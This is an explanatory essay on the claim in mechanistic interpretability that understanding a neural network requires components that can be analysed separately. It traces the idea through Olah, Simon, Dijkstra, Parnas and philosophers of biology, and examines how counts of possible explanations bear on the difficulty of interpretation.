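# The argument that understanding a neural network requires parts that can be analysed separately

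## What does the argument claim?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It passes data, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for words, through a series of layers to produce a prediction. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which is one of the adjustable values, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, while the activations change with every input. Researchers treat the list of activations in a layer as a point in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron.

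People design the training process but do not choose the resulting weights, so nobody knows in advance how a trained network reaches its answers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out by examining the network's internals. Many in the field hold that people can understand a large network only if it divides into components they can study one at a time. A component is any part into which someone divides a network for study, such as a neuron, a piece of the weights or a direction in activation space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with nearly thirty authors, describes the aim as taking a network apart to "study its parts in isolation". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits up the weights of a small language model, says that reverse engineering requires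 "simpler parts that we can study in relative isolation". The word "relative" allows for parts that affect each other a little.

People who accept the argument disagree about which parts to use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists the choice of parts as a core open problem of the field, since neurons and the other obvious units often have no clear role of their own.

Proponents argue that we need separable parts because parts that affect one another can combine in more ways than anyone could examine. Stating this argument properly requires a measure of how much two parts affect one another.

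### What an interaction is

Take a function f of two quantities, a and b, and choose a baseline value for each, written 0, which stands for "switched off". The interaction between a and b is

f(a,b) − f(a,0) − f(0,b) + f(0,0)

The formula is easier to read when regrouped as [f(a,b) − f(0,b)] − [f(a,0) − f(0,0)]. The first bracket is the effect of switching a on while b is on, and the second is the same effect while b is off. If the two effects are equal, the interaction is zero. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) similarly describes an interaction as the effect of one variable depending on the state of a second.

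When a = 3 and b = 4, the formula gives 7 − 3 − 4 + 0 = 0 for the sum f(a,b) = a + b. For the product f(a,b) = a × b, it gives 12 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 12, so the whole output is interaction. Any function of the form g(a) + h(b) has zero interaction, even if g and h are nonlinear. Such a function is additive, meaning that each of its terms depends on only one quantity.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, picture the four evaluations as heights above the corners of a rectangle and ask whether a flat plane passes through all of them. One of their examples is ReLU(a + b), which looks nearly additive. With a = 2 and b = 1, the interaction is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. With a = 2 and b = −1, it is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1, because the ReLU removes the effect of b alone but not its effect when added to a. So an interaction can be zero for some values of a and b and nonzero for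 others. Its size also depends on the baseline. With 1 as the "off" value for both quantities, the product above gives 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6 instead of 12, while a sum gives zero for every baseline.

The same method works for larger groups. For three components, it adds eight evaluations with alternating signs, which gives what remains after subtracting what single components and pairs account for. The order of an interaction is the number of components involved.

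In the formula, a and b need not be inputs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies it inside a network, to one component and everything that bypasses that component. The method runs the network twice on each of two inputs, once normally and once with the component's activation replaced by the one it would have on the other input, while the rest of the network runs as usual. The interaction is zero if the combined effect is the sum of the component's effect and the effect of the rest.

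### Olah's comparison with computer programs

The argument's best-known source is *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), an informal essay by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic. Olah begins with the curse of dimensionality, which is that the volume of a space grows exponentially with the number of its dimensions. He asks how a person can understand a function over such a space without spending an exponential amount of time. This adapts the usual question, which is how a network can learn such a function from a limited amount of data.

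Even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2^100 possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Going through them all at a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and says that the number exceeds that of the atoms in the observable universe. That is an overstatement, since the usual estimate is around 10^80 atoms and a black-and-white picture needs about 266 pixels to have more versions than that, but the argument doesn't depend on this comparison.

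Olah mentions two ways around the problem, though neither shows how a large network behaves in general. One is to study toy networks with very few inputs. The other is to study a large network only in the neighbourhood of a single input, which is roughly what saliency maps do when they mark the pixels that mattered most for one prediction.

Most of those 2^100 pictures are meaningless static, so an obvious objection is that one could study only the inputs that occur in practice. Olah says he was once quite invested in this approach, but he replies that realistic inputs probably still take up a great many dimensions, though fewer than possible inputs do. In any photograph, an arbitrary object could enter the frame from any side, and each of these changes is a separate direction in which the picture can vary while staying realistic. He doesn't estimate how many such directions there are, so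 his reply rests on plausibility. It is fairly plausible, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Cutting a million dimensions to a thousand still leaves a number of cases with hundreds of digits. A second reason to consider other inputs comes from a later essay, *Interpretability Dreams*, in which Olah (2023) hopes eventually to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers inputs that nobody has collected.

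Olah then points out that programmers already cope with this problem. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, but its code may be one line long. The code describes what the program does without listing the inputs, so a person who reads it can understand all the cases at once. A network's weights are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but operating systems are enormous too, and people manage to reverse engineer those. Olah concludes that interpretability should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, so nobody should expect it to give short, simple answers.

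Exponentially many inputs therefore do not rule out understanding a network, but the difficulty returns when someone tries to interpret its weights. A line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Reverse engineers usually start without variable names and may not know where in the computer's memory one variable ends and the next begins, so they have to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one means. Olah compares a network's weights to a program's instructions, its architecture to the processor, and its activations to the memory. A weight describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, so understanding it requires knowing what both activations represent. But a layer's activations are a point in a high-dimensional space, and the curse of dimensionality applies to that space too. Computer memory is also high-dimensional,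 and people can understand it because it divides into variables that they can reason about separately. Olah concludes that activations must likewise divide into pieces that someone can understand independently.

He allows one exception. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with layers of ordinary neurons. Without the ordinary neurons, enough of the network is linear that researchers can write the whole computation in terms of its inputs and outputs, without interpreting the states in between. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, say that this worked for a one-layer attention-only network but becomes impossible once the network has even one layer of ReLU neurons. The exception is narrow because practical language models have such layers.

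Olah proposes features as the parts. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. A direction can run across many neurons, and a layer may hold more features than it has neurons (superposition). Single neurons are not always suitable parts. In the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

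Olah also separates features from modularity. He expects modularity to make networks easier to understand, as it does with ordinary code, but he thinks features are what make understanding possible. A program written as one giant function is hard to read, whereas he calls a program whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables "terrifying". Bushnaq and colleagues write that without modularity nobody could decompose a network into separable units at all. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Bushnaq and colleagues use "modular" for a network with distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, while Olah means the way programmers organise code into chunks.

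### The argument in numbered premises

With its unstated assumptions filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. To understand a network is to be able to say what it does across its whole range of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tried.
2. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension, and so does the number of possible activation states, so nobody can reach understanding by going through the cases.
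3. Keeping to realistic inputs does not remove the problem, because realistic inputs also vary in a great many independent ways.
4. The weights describe the network completely without listing cases, so a person who could read them would escape the exponential cost.
5. Reading a weight requires knowing what the activations on either side of it mean.
6. A person can find out what the activations mean only if they divide into components, each with a meaning that does not depend on the values of the others.
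7. Given a combination rule, which states how the separately explained components together produce the output, the explanations of the components add up to an explanation of the network.

Premises 1 to 6 yield the conclusion that understanding a large network requires separable components. Premise 7 concerns whether such components would be enough.

Premise 1 sets a demanding standard for understanding, and not everyone accepts it as the only one. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely. Under the second part of this definition, somebody who only wants to switch off one unwanted behaviour may not need to cover the whole input space, so the argument applies much less to them.

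Premise 2 needs a qualification that Olah does not spell out: a large number of states is not a problem in itself. Suppose a function depends on 100 on/off switches. If it is additive, 101 measurements (one with every switch off, and one with each switch on alone) determine its value in all 2^100 cases. If pairs of switches also interact but larger groups do not, 5,051 measurements are enough. All 2^100 measurements are needed only when interactions of every order may occur. The exponential growth in measurements therefore comes from the interactions. How bad it is for a real network depends on how many interactions there are and of what order, which has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the number of states.

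The argument depends most on premise 6. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the property it relies on decomposability. A network has this property if its activations break up into features whose meaning does not depend on the value of other features. They say this is what lets people reason about a model without holding all of it in their heads. This describes well what separable parts would do for us. The word "only" in the premise adds a further claim, and the comparison with programs gives that claim limited support, because it shows one way people have made a large memory readable and does not rule out others.

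### Local reasoning

Separable components allow a person to use local reasoning, which means drawing conclusions about one component that stay true whatever the others are doing. Once they have established such a conclusion, they don't need to check it again each time they learn something about another part of the network.

Whether the effect of a can be analysed separately from b depends on whether they interact. If the interaction between a and b is zero at every setting, a has the same effect on the output for every value of b, so a single measurement of that effect holds generally. Otherwise, a claim such as "switching a on raises the output by 3" is true for some values of b and false for others.

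But some conclusions can be reached locally even where interactions are strong. If a unit multiplies its two inputs, the inputs interact as strongly as they could, yet "this unit multiplies its inputs" is true whatever the inputs are and whatever happens elsewhere in the network. Whether local reasoning works therefore depends partly on the kind of conclusion. It can establish what a component computes from its immediate inputs despite a lot of interaction, but often not how much that component matters to the final output.

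Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, turn the first kind of statement into a formal condition. They count a system as interpretable to someone who can reliably predict what it will do, and they note that checking this by brute force for n yes/no variables means filling in a table with 2^n entries. To avoid this, they treat interpretability as a Markovian property. In probability theory, a process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its present state. In their version, once the values of a variable's immediate neighbours are known, the rest of the system carries no further information about that variable. A person can then understand each step separately. In their example, Donald Duck has lost the manual for his thermostat. By turning the wheel and watching the display, he learns how the wheel relates to the heat without needing to know anything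 about the electronics.

Describing a system can take far fewer numbers when each variable depends directly on only a few others. Twenty yes/no variables have 2^20 joint states, a little over a million. If they form a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before it, 39 probabilities describe the system completely: one for the first variable and two for each of the other nineteen.

However, it shrinks quickly as the neighbourhoods grow, because a yes/no variable that depends directly on k others needs up to 2^k numbers of its own. This is a difficulty for transformers, where every component adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream, which all later layers read. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, information can always bypass any one component. A late component can therefore have nearly everything before it as a neighbour. If we treat the whole residual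 stream at a given depth as a single neighbour, the Markovian condition does hold between layers. But the stream is a high-dimensional vector, and someone still has to interpret it, which leads back to premise 6.

### Helpful, sufficient or necessary

People who accept the argument draw different conclusions from it. Some claim that separable components help us understand a network, some that they are sufficient for understanding it, and some that they are necessary. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

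Few people dispute that separately analysable parts make a network easier to understand. Someone who can study a part once and rely on the result has less work than someone who has to study it again in every context, and even a partial division of the network would bring some of this benefit.

Premise 7 concerns sufficiency. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test for whether a model is explainable, which requires both separable parts and an explanation of how they combine. Suppose that one part of a medical model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. Even if we understand both parts perfectly, we still don't know whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them or does something more complicated. The combination therefore needs its own explanation and evidence. Merry and colleagues carry out the full test on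 PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that doctors use in New Zealand, so parts plus a combination rule are sufficient in at least one real case, although PREDICT is far smaller than a language model.

In deep networks, working out how the parts combine may be harder than understanding each part. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) describes the usual practice as explaining what is present at each layer separately, which leaves open how those pieces combine across many layers to produce the output. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with depth, so the combinatorial problem that separable parts were meant to solve within a layer can recur between layers.

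The number of features is another obstacle. Olah concedes in *Interpretability Dreams* that features might avoid the exponential problem and still be too numerous for anyone to understand. He hopes they fall into families (the same detector at many angles, for example), so that a person could learn the pattern instead of every instance, much as people find their way around a large database. If that is right, separable features are enough only if they also have some further organisation.

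The boldest claim is that understanding a network requires parts that can be analysed separately. Bricken and colleagues come close to it when they write that they "do not currently see a way" to make sense of so large a space, or even search it, without dividing it into independent components. They are reporting what they could think of in 2023, and do not claim to have proved that no other way exists. Olah similarly wrote in 2022 that being able to break representations into independently understandable parts "seems essential". Merry and colleagues do not make the claim; they say that a model that passes their test is explainable, but leave open whether a model that fails it might be explainable in some other way.

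The closest thing to a formal result is a theorem in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, by Barbiero and colleagues. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for checking, in fewer than exponentially many steps, that a user's predictions match a model's. A smaller set of intermediate variables must carry all the information the inputs contain about the answer, and it must be possible to translate those variables into the user's own concepts without changing their meaning. The theorem therefore requires compression, but it allows the intermediate variables to interact densely with each other. With K of them, the table to check still has a number of entries exponential in K. A person who has reduced a million inputs to fifty intermediate variables has met the first condition, but may still be unable to understand any of the fifty without the other forty-nine.

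## Where did the idea come from before it was applied to neural networks?

Between the 1960s and the 1990s, an economist, several computer scientists and several philosophers of biology asked how people understand systems with too many states to examine. Their answers all involve dividing the system into parts. But they had different reasons for expecting that the parts could be analysed separately, and those reasons may not apply to a network that nobody designed.

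### Strong links inside, weak links between

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found artificial intelligence research, looked for properties that business firms, cells and molecules might share. He called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in ways that aren't simple, so that even someone who knows all the parts and the laws connecting them can't easily work out what the whole will do. He argued that many such systems consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, and so on.

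His main example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at the same temperature.

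Suppose, for example, that a temperature difference between two cubicles in a room halves every 20 minutes, and a difference between two rooms takes a hundred times as long to halve, or about 33 hours. After three hours, the difference within the room has halved nine times, to 0.2% of its original size, while the difference between the rooms has shrunk by only 6%.

In a table of the rates of heat flow between every two cubicles, with cubicles from the same room next to each other, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal. Every number outside the blocks is zero or very small. Simon calls a system with such a table nearly decomposable. He and the economist Albert Ando had worked out that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only through some aggregate in the long run. In the building, the aggregate is a room's average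 temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough after the first few hours.

Simon calls the links between cubicles "interactions", but he means coupling, or how strongly one part influences another, which differs from interaction as defined earlier. Heat flow is linear, so a cubicle's later temperature is a weighted sum of all the starting temperatures, and the interaction is zero even between strongly coupled cubicles, such as those that share a thin partition. Weak coupling does imply a small interaction, though. If b has little effect on a part whatever a is doing, the interaction between a and b must be small, because it is the difference between two small effects.

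Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems. He maintains that they are still common in nature, though sometimes with exceptions. In an economy, for example, most industries depend closely on only a few others, but consumers have strong links to nearly every industry.

### Why such systems might be common

Simon's explanation is a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them. Tempus builds each watch as a single unit, and if he puts down an unfinished one to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora joins parts into stable groups of ten, joins ten of those groups into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch. That makes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies per watch, and when he answers the phone, he loses only the one he is working on.

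If there is a 1% chance of a call while either man adds a part, Hora finishes an assembly of ten without interruption with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. Tempus must complete 1,000 steps in a row without a call, and the probability of that is 0.99^1000, or roughly 4 in 100,000. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. This is about twice the right figure, because Simon counts only five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten of them run to the full ten parts. The exact expected number of steps for an assembly of n parts is (0.99^−n − 1)/0.01. This gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and about 1,170 for all of Hora's assemblies together, a ratio of about 2,000, which supports the argument just as well.

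Simon concludes that hierarchies are the complex forms that "have the time to evolve". This claim is about how systems come to exist and leaves open whether anyone can understand them.

Another of his examples, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, is closer to that problem. A thief who tries combinations blindly should expect to go through half of the 100^10 possibilities, or fifty billion billion. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 10 × 50 = 500 tries. The door still opens only when all ten dials are correct, which is an interaction of order ten. The clicks don't remove that interaction, but they give the thief separate evidence about each dial from inside the lock.

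Simon points out that someone studying the relations between two nations doesn't need to follow every pair of citizens. He adds that if important complex systems exist without this structure, they "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would take more memory and computation than people have. He presents this as plausible but does not try to prove it.

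The remark also weakens some of the evidence for his view. People may understand the world because it is hierarchical, or it may only look hierarchical because they overlook whatever isn't. Simon thinks the first explanation is at least half the truth, mainly because of his watchmaker parable. Still, if people fail to notice or understand systems that can't be analysed in separate parts, a long list of well-understood systems that can be is weak evidence about complex systems in general.

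### Effort that grows with the length of the program

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, began by asking how anyone could know that a machine works correctly. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, or about 1.8 × 10^16. At tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years.

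The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need all of them to be right. Premise 1 of the argument about neural networks requires the same of an explanation. Testing a sample isn't enough, since it may miss whole classes of difficult cases. Dijkstra concludes that people have to use the circuit's internal structure to show that it is correct, and can't treat it as a black box. His shorter paper *Structured programming* similarly concludes that a proof of a program's correctness "should depend only upon the program text".

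Reading a program's text does not necessarily take less effort than testing it. A program with fifty yes/no choices in a row can take 2^50 different routes, and checking them one by one is no better than testing inputs. Dijkstra wants the effort of understanding a program to be proportional to its length, with both measured loosely. He therefore restricts programmers to putting steps in sequence, choosing between alternatives, and repeating a step. Each of these constructions has one entrance and one exit, so someone reading the surrounding program needs to know its net effect but not the route taken inside it.

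One of his examples computes the remainder of a divided by d. The program sets r equal to a and D equal to d, and doubles D until it is larger than r. It then halves D repeatedly until D is back at d. After each halving, it subtracts D from r if D is no larger than r. For 100 divided by 7, D doubles to 112, then halves to 56, 28, 14 and 7. Subtracting 56, 28 and 14 reduces r from 100 to 44, then 16, then 2. Since 7 is larger than 2, the remainder is 2.

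Each halving may or may not lead to a subtraction, so four halvings allow 16 routes through the program and fifty allow 2^50, but Dijkstra's proof needs only two cases. Before each halving r is less than D, so afterwards r is less than twice the new D. If the new D fits into r, the program subtracts it, which leaves r less than D. If it doesn't fit, r is already less than D. Either way r is less than D again, and by induction this holds however often the step repeats. At the end D equals d, so r is less than d. The program has subtracted only multiples of d, so r is the remainder.

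The parts of this program are not separable in Simon's sense, because r and D affect each other at every step. A reader can still check one step without knowing the earlier steps, because every step preserves a certain statement. Local reasoning can therefore work without weak coupling, as long as someone finds such a statement.

In Dijkstra's case, a short proof exists because the programmer arranged the program to have one. He treats this as the programmer's duty and does not claim that programs in general have short proofs. He also points out that large programs leave little room for error. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability about p^N, so a program with a thousand components that are each 99.9% reliable has only a 37% chance of being correct.

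David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how programmers should divide a system into modules. He compared two ways of dividing a small program that produces an alphabetical index. The first had a module for each processing step, such as reading the lines, rearranging them and sorting them. All these modules relied on how the lines were stored in memory, so a programmer who changed that format had to change every module. In the second version, each module hid one design decision, such as the storage format, and the other modules interacted with it only through a few agreed operations. Changing the format then affected only one module. Parnas called this information hiding. Only the second version let someone study a module without knowing how the others worked inside, so the obvious way to divide a system, by processing step, may be the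 wrong one.

### A strategy that can fail

A biologist can't require an organism to have separable parts, and doesn't know beforehand whether it has any. In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, which opens their book *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers of science Bechtel and Richardson therefore treat taking a system apart as a research strategy that may turn out to be mistaken. In the first half of the strategy, decomposition, researchers divide an activity of the whole system into a few simpler functions, which they assume barely affect one another. In the second half, localisation, they assign each function to some part of the system, though that part may be spread out in space.

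Researchers start by assuming that a system's parts can be analysed separately because human memory and attention are limited. Bechtel and Richardson use a calculation by the geneticist Richard Lewontin to show how much harder a problem becomes without this assumption. Suppose someone wants to predict the genetic make-up of a population and considers six places on the chromosomes, with ten variants of a gene at each. If offspring inherit the variants at different places independently, the researcher needs to track only 6 × 9 = 54 frequencies (nine per place, since the tenth follows from the others). If certain variants tend to be inherited together, the researcher has to track the frequencies of whole combinations, and the number rises to 10^6 − 1 = 999,999.

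The most favourable case for the strategy is a whole that is merely the sum of its parts. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, gave four conditions for this in 1986:

1. Swapping parts makes no difference.
2. Adding or removing parts leaves the property the same in kind, though its amount may change.
3. Taking the whole apart and putting it together in another way makes no difference.
4. The parts neither help nor hinder one another.

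The weight of a heap of bricks meets all four conditions, but its height does not, because height depends on how the bricks are stacked. The retina fails the fourth because an active nerve cell there reduces its neighbours' activity.

These conditions are stricter than additivity. The function 2a + 3b has no interaction between a and b, but swapping their values changes the result. Bechtel and Richardson emphasise the fourth condition and expect the other three to follow from it if the parts are chosen well, which in this example would mean taking 2a and 3b as the parts. The fourth condition is also the one that matters for studying components one at a time, because that doesn't require the components to be interchangeable.

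Few interesting systems are simply the sum of their parts. In a nearly decomposable system, the arrangement of the parts affects what the whole does, but researchers can still learn what each part does by studying it alone. In what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system, what a part does depends on the rest. For example, biochemists in the early twentieth century described the metabolism of cells as a sequence of separate reactions. Then they discovered coenzymes, which adjust the breakdown of food to the work the cell is doing, and realized that the simple sequence was badly wrong. Bechtel and Richardson think such failures often teach more than successes do, because they reveal influences that nobody had considered.

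Removing a part can cause a fault even if the part's function was not to prevent that fault. The psychologist Richard Gregory gave the example of a radio that hums after someone removes a resistor. The observation is correct, but it does not show that the resistor's function was to suppress hum.

Wimsatt and the biologist Richard Levins also objected to Simon's evolutionary argument. Even if complex systems form most easily from parts that were stable on their own, the parts keep changing after they join. They specialise and come to depend on each other, so the system becomes less decomposable over time. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, were once independent organisms, but today nobody can explain how they work without referring to the rest of the cell. If this objection is right, the watchmaker story explains at most why systems start out with separable parts.

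### Biological explanations without decomposition

Some philosophers think that biologists already explain certain systems without taking them apart. In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2012) were responding to mechanists such as Bechtel, David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who held that any explanation of a biological system must ultimately rest on a mechanism, even if it takes the form of equations describing change over time. Silberstein and Chemero argue that mechanistic explanation just means decomposition plus localisation, and that systems neuroscience, which studies large networks of nerve cells, contains explanations that fit neither. If so, mechanists must either stretch their definition or accept counterexamples.

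Graph theory, the mathematics of networks of points and links, offers explanations of this type. In a ring of 1,000 nerve cells, each linked to the five nearest cells on either side, a signal takes about 50 steps on average to travel from one cell to another. Adding a few random long-distance links shortens the average route considerably. The pattern of links explains why signals then spread quickly, and there is no sensible way to assign a share of that speed to each cell.

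*Getting over Atomism* defends the mechanists against what it calls "holist inferences". Critics of decomposition infer that nobody can divide a system into functions, because its parts behave differently in different contexts, affect one another all the time and depend on the surrounding network. That inference is too quick, since a researcher can describe what a part does in each context. But the description can grow exponentially with the number of conditions that matter, in which case decomposition is still possible but may no longer make the system easier to analyse.

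Mechanists can also reply that a part may be a whole distributed network. Bechtel and Richardson already allowed a function to belong to something spread across the system. This answers many counterexamples but weakens the claim. If the "part" includes most of the brain, identifying it doesn't make the brain much easier to study.

A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, argues that the problem lies in organisms themselves, not just in describing them as networks. It cites their dependence on context and constraints that act on the whole system. Working biologists seem to have found a compromise. According to *Constraint-based reasoning in cell biology* (2024), they often establish the cellular context of a phenomenon first and use it to decide how to divide the system into molecular parts. They still decompose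 the cell, but they don't expect to learn a molecule's function by studying it outside a cell.

### From built and evolved systems to trained ones

Dijkstra and Parnas could count on separable parts where programmers followed their rules, but nobody imposes such rules on the inside of a neural network. Olah compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a program without its variable names. A person doing that can assume the programmer used variables, but nobody wrote a network's weights, so there is no guarantee that they contain anything similar.

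Simon's argument doesn't require a designer, but it does assume that unfinished work falls apart when interrupted. In neural network training, the algorithm changes all the weights a little at a time and engineers can save them at any point, so an interruption loses almost no work. A weaker version of the argument may still hold, because a network might have to learn something simple and useful before it can learn something more complicated that builds on it. But the algorithm calculates each small change to a weight using the current values of all the others. The weights therefore adapt to one another from the first step, which seems closer to how mitochondria and their host cells evolved together than to how Hora built watches from separately finished parts.

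The mathematics of near-decomposability does not transfer directly either. Simon's two results concern systems that settle down over time, quickly within subsystems and slowly between them. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so there is no long run in which differences could even out. Simon could also treat consumers as the one exception in an otherwise nearly decomposable economy. The residual stream resembles those consumers, but it is the main route by which a transformer's components affect each other.

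If nearly decomposable systems are as rare among possible systems as Simon says, there would have to be some reason for a trained network to be one. Neither the example of careful programmers nor Simon's example of interrupted watchmakers supplies that reason, though training might favour separable parts for another. Wimsatt's test would still apply in that case, because it only compares the strength of the links within the proposed subsystems with the strength of the links between them. Bechtel and Richardson read this comparison as an estimate of how wrong researchers' predictions will be if they treat the subsystems as separate. They hold that researchers can find out whether a system is decomposable only by assuming that it is and seeing how closely the resulting model matches the system's behaviour.

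## How large is the space of explanations, and does its size make the search hard?

Testing whether a network divides into separable parts requires first choosing a division. Even a tiny network can be divided in a huge number of ways, and supporters of the argument often cite such numbers. But they cite several different ones, and none of them is enough to determine how hard it is to find an explanation.

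### Four counts

Merry and colleagues' example of a dense network is small, with four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and one output. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which makes 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336 connections, or edges. If each input is either 0 or 1, the counts are as follows.

| Count | General rule | In this network |
|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 2^n for n yes/no inputs | 16 |
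| Groups of two or more inputs that might interact | 2^n − n − 1 | 11 |
| Paths from an input to the output | product of the layer widths | 1,024 |
| Subgraphs (any selection of edges) | 2^(number of edges) | about 1.4 × 10^101 |

The first two counts are close because they describe the same function in two ways. A function of n yes/no inputs has 2^n values, which convert into 2^n terms, one for each subset of the inputs. Of those subsets, n + 1 have fewer than two members and so contain no interactions. If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the number of possible inputs becomes infinite while the number of subsets stays the same.

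The numbers of paths and subgraphs depend on the wiring. With ten hidden layers of 16 neurons instead of two, the network would have 2,384 edges, about 4.4 trillion paths, and a number of subgraphs with 718 digits, but still only 11 groups of inputs that might interact. The number of options also depends on the unit being selected. Selecting whole neurons from the 32 hidden ones in the original network gives 2^32 options, or about 4.3 billion, compared with about 10^101 for selecting edges.

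Each count matters for a different task. The number of inputs matters for checking a claim case by case, and the number of interacting groups determines how many measurements it takes to describe the network's behaviour. The number of subgraphs matters for finding meaningful parts inside the network, and the number of paths matters for working out how pieces in different layers combine. A network can be large by one count and small by another. The example above has more than a googol (10^100) subgraphs, but a table with 16 rows would record its output for every input.

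### Covering the parts and their combinations

Merry and colleagues cite the number of subgraphs to explain why dense networks fail their test for explainability. The test starts from what they call an annotation, which consists of a subgraph, a claim about what it does, and evidence for the claim. In one example, the claim is that a subgraph produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence is a short calculation showing that the curve has zero slope at 50 and bends upwards.

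Some annotations explain a part in isolation, and others explain how explained parts combine. Together they form a tree with the whole model at the top. A complete explanation needs structural coverage, which means that every node of the model belongs to some explained part, and compositional coverage, which means that every combination of parts has its own explanation. For PREDICT, the heart disease model mentioned earlier, Merry and colleagues wrote 12 annotations for single predictors, four for groups such as demographics, and one for how everything adds up to a patient's risk. In a decision tree, which is simpler still, each route from the root to a leaf is a part, and the combination rule is that exactly one route applies to any input.

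They also require that the intended audience can understand and use the explanation. A complete explanation can therefore still fail, as they say a regression with 10,000 variables does.

Merry and colleagues argue that nobody can make even the first annotations in a dense network. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so nothing marks where one part ends and another begins. Anyone looking for parts with a meaningful function would have to search all 2^336 subgraphs. In a sparse network, they argue, a neuron that connects to only three of the 16 neurons in the next layer already suggests a boundary.

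### Why the count proves little

A sparse network with 336 edges has 2^336 subgraphs, the same number as a dense network with 336 edges, so the number of subgraphs cannot distinguish the two cases. A linear regression with 336 inputs also has 2^336 subgraphs, and its parts are obvious. Merry and colleagues' case rests on the missing boundaries. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns the wiring, and training may push many of a dense network's weights close to zero. The trained weights could then mark boundaries that the wiring diagram doesn't show.

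People often find the right candidate easily among exponentially many. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, yet a person can sort one in a few minutes. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route across a road map without listing every route, because the shortest route to a town must begin with the shortest route to the town before it. In Simon's example of a faulty safe, each dial clicks when it reaches the correct setting. In all three cases, someone can tell whether one step is right before completing the rest.

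The same is true of some machine learning models. In the single-author preprint *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks when an input can be removed from a system without changing any of its decisions. One test case is a digit-image classifier that takes 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. That allows 4^16 inputs, about 4.3 billion, but the classifier is a decision tree, and each leaf gives a single prediction for a whole box of inputs. Comparing the leaves in pairs is therefore enough to show whether some blocks are dispensable. If two leaves give different predictions but overlap on all the remaining blocks, the removal would change a decision. Simas found that 15 of the 16 blocks are necessary. On the 510 distinct images held back for testing, 11 had seemed to be enough, so checking only a sample of inputs would have given the wrong answer.

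Conversely, a search can be hard even when there is only one candidate. Simas proves that, for a compact circuit of logic gates, checking a proposal to remove one particular input is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. A count of subgraphs gives the number of candidates but doesn't measure how difficult each one is to check.

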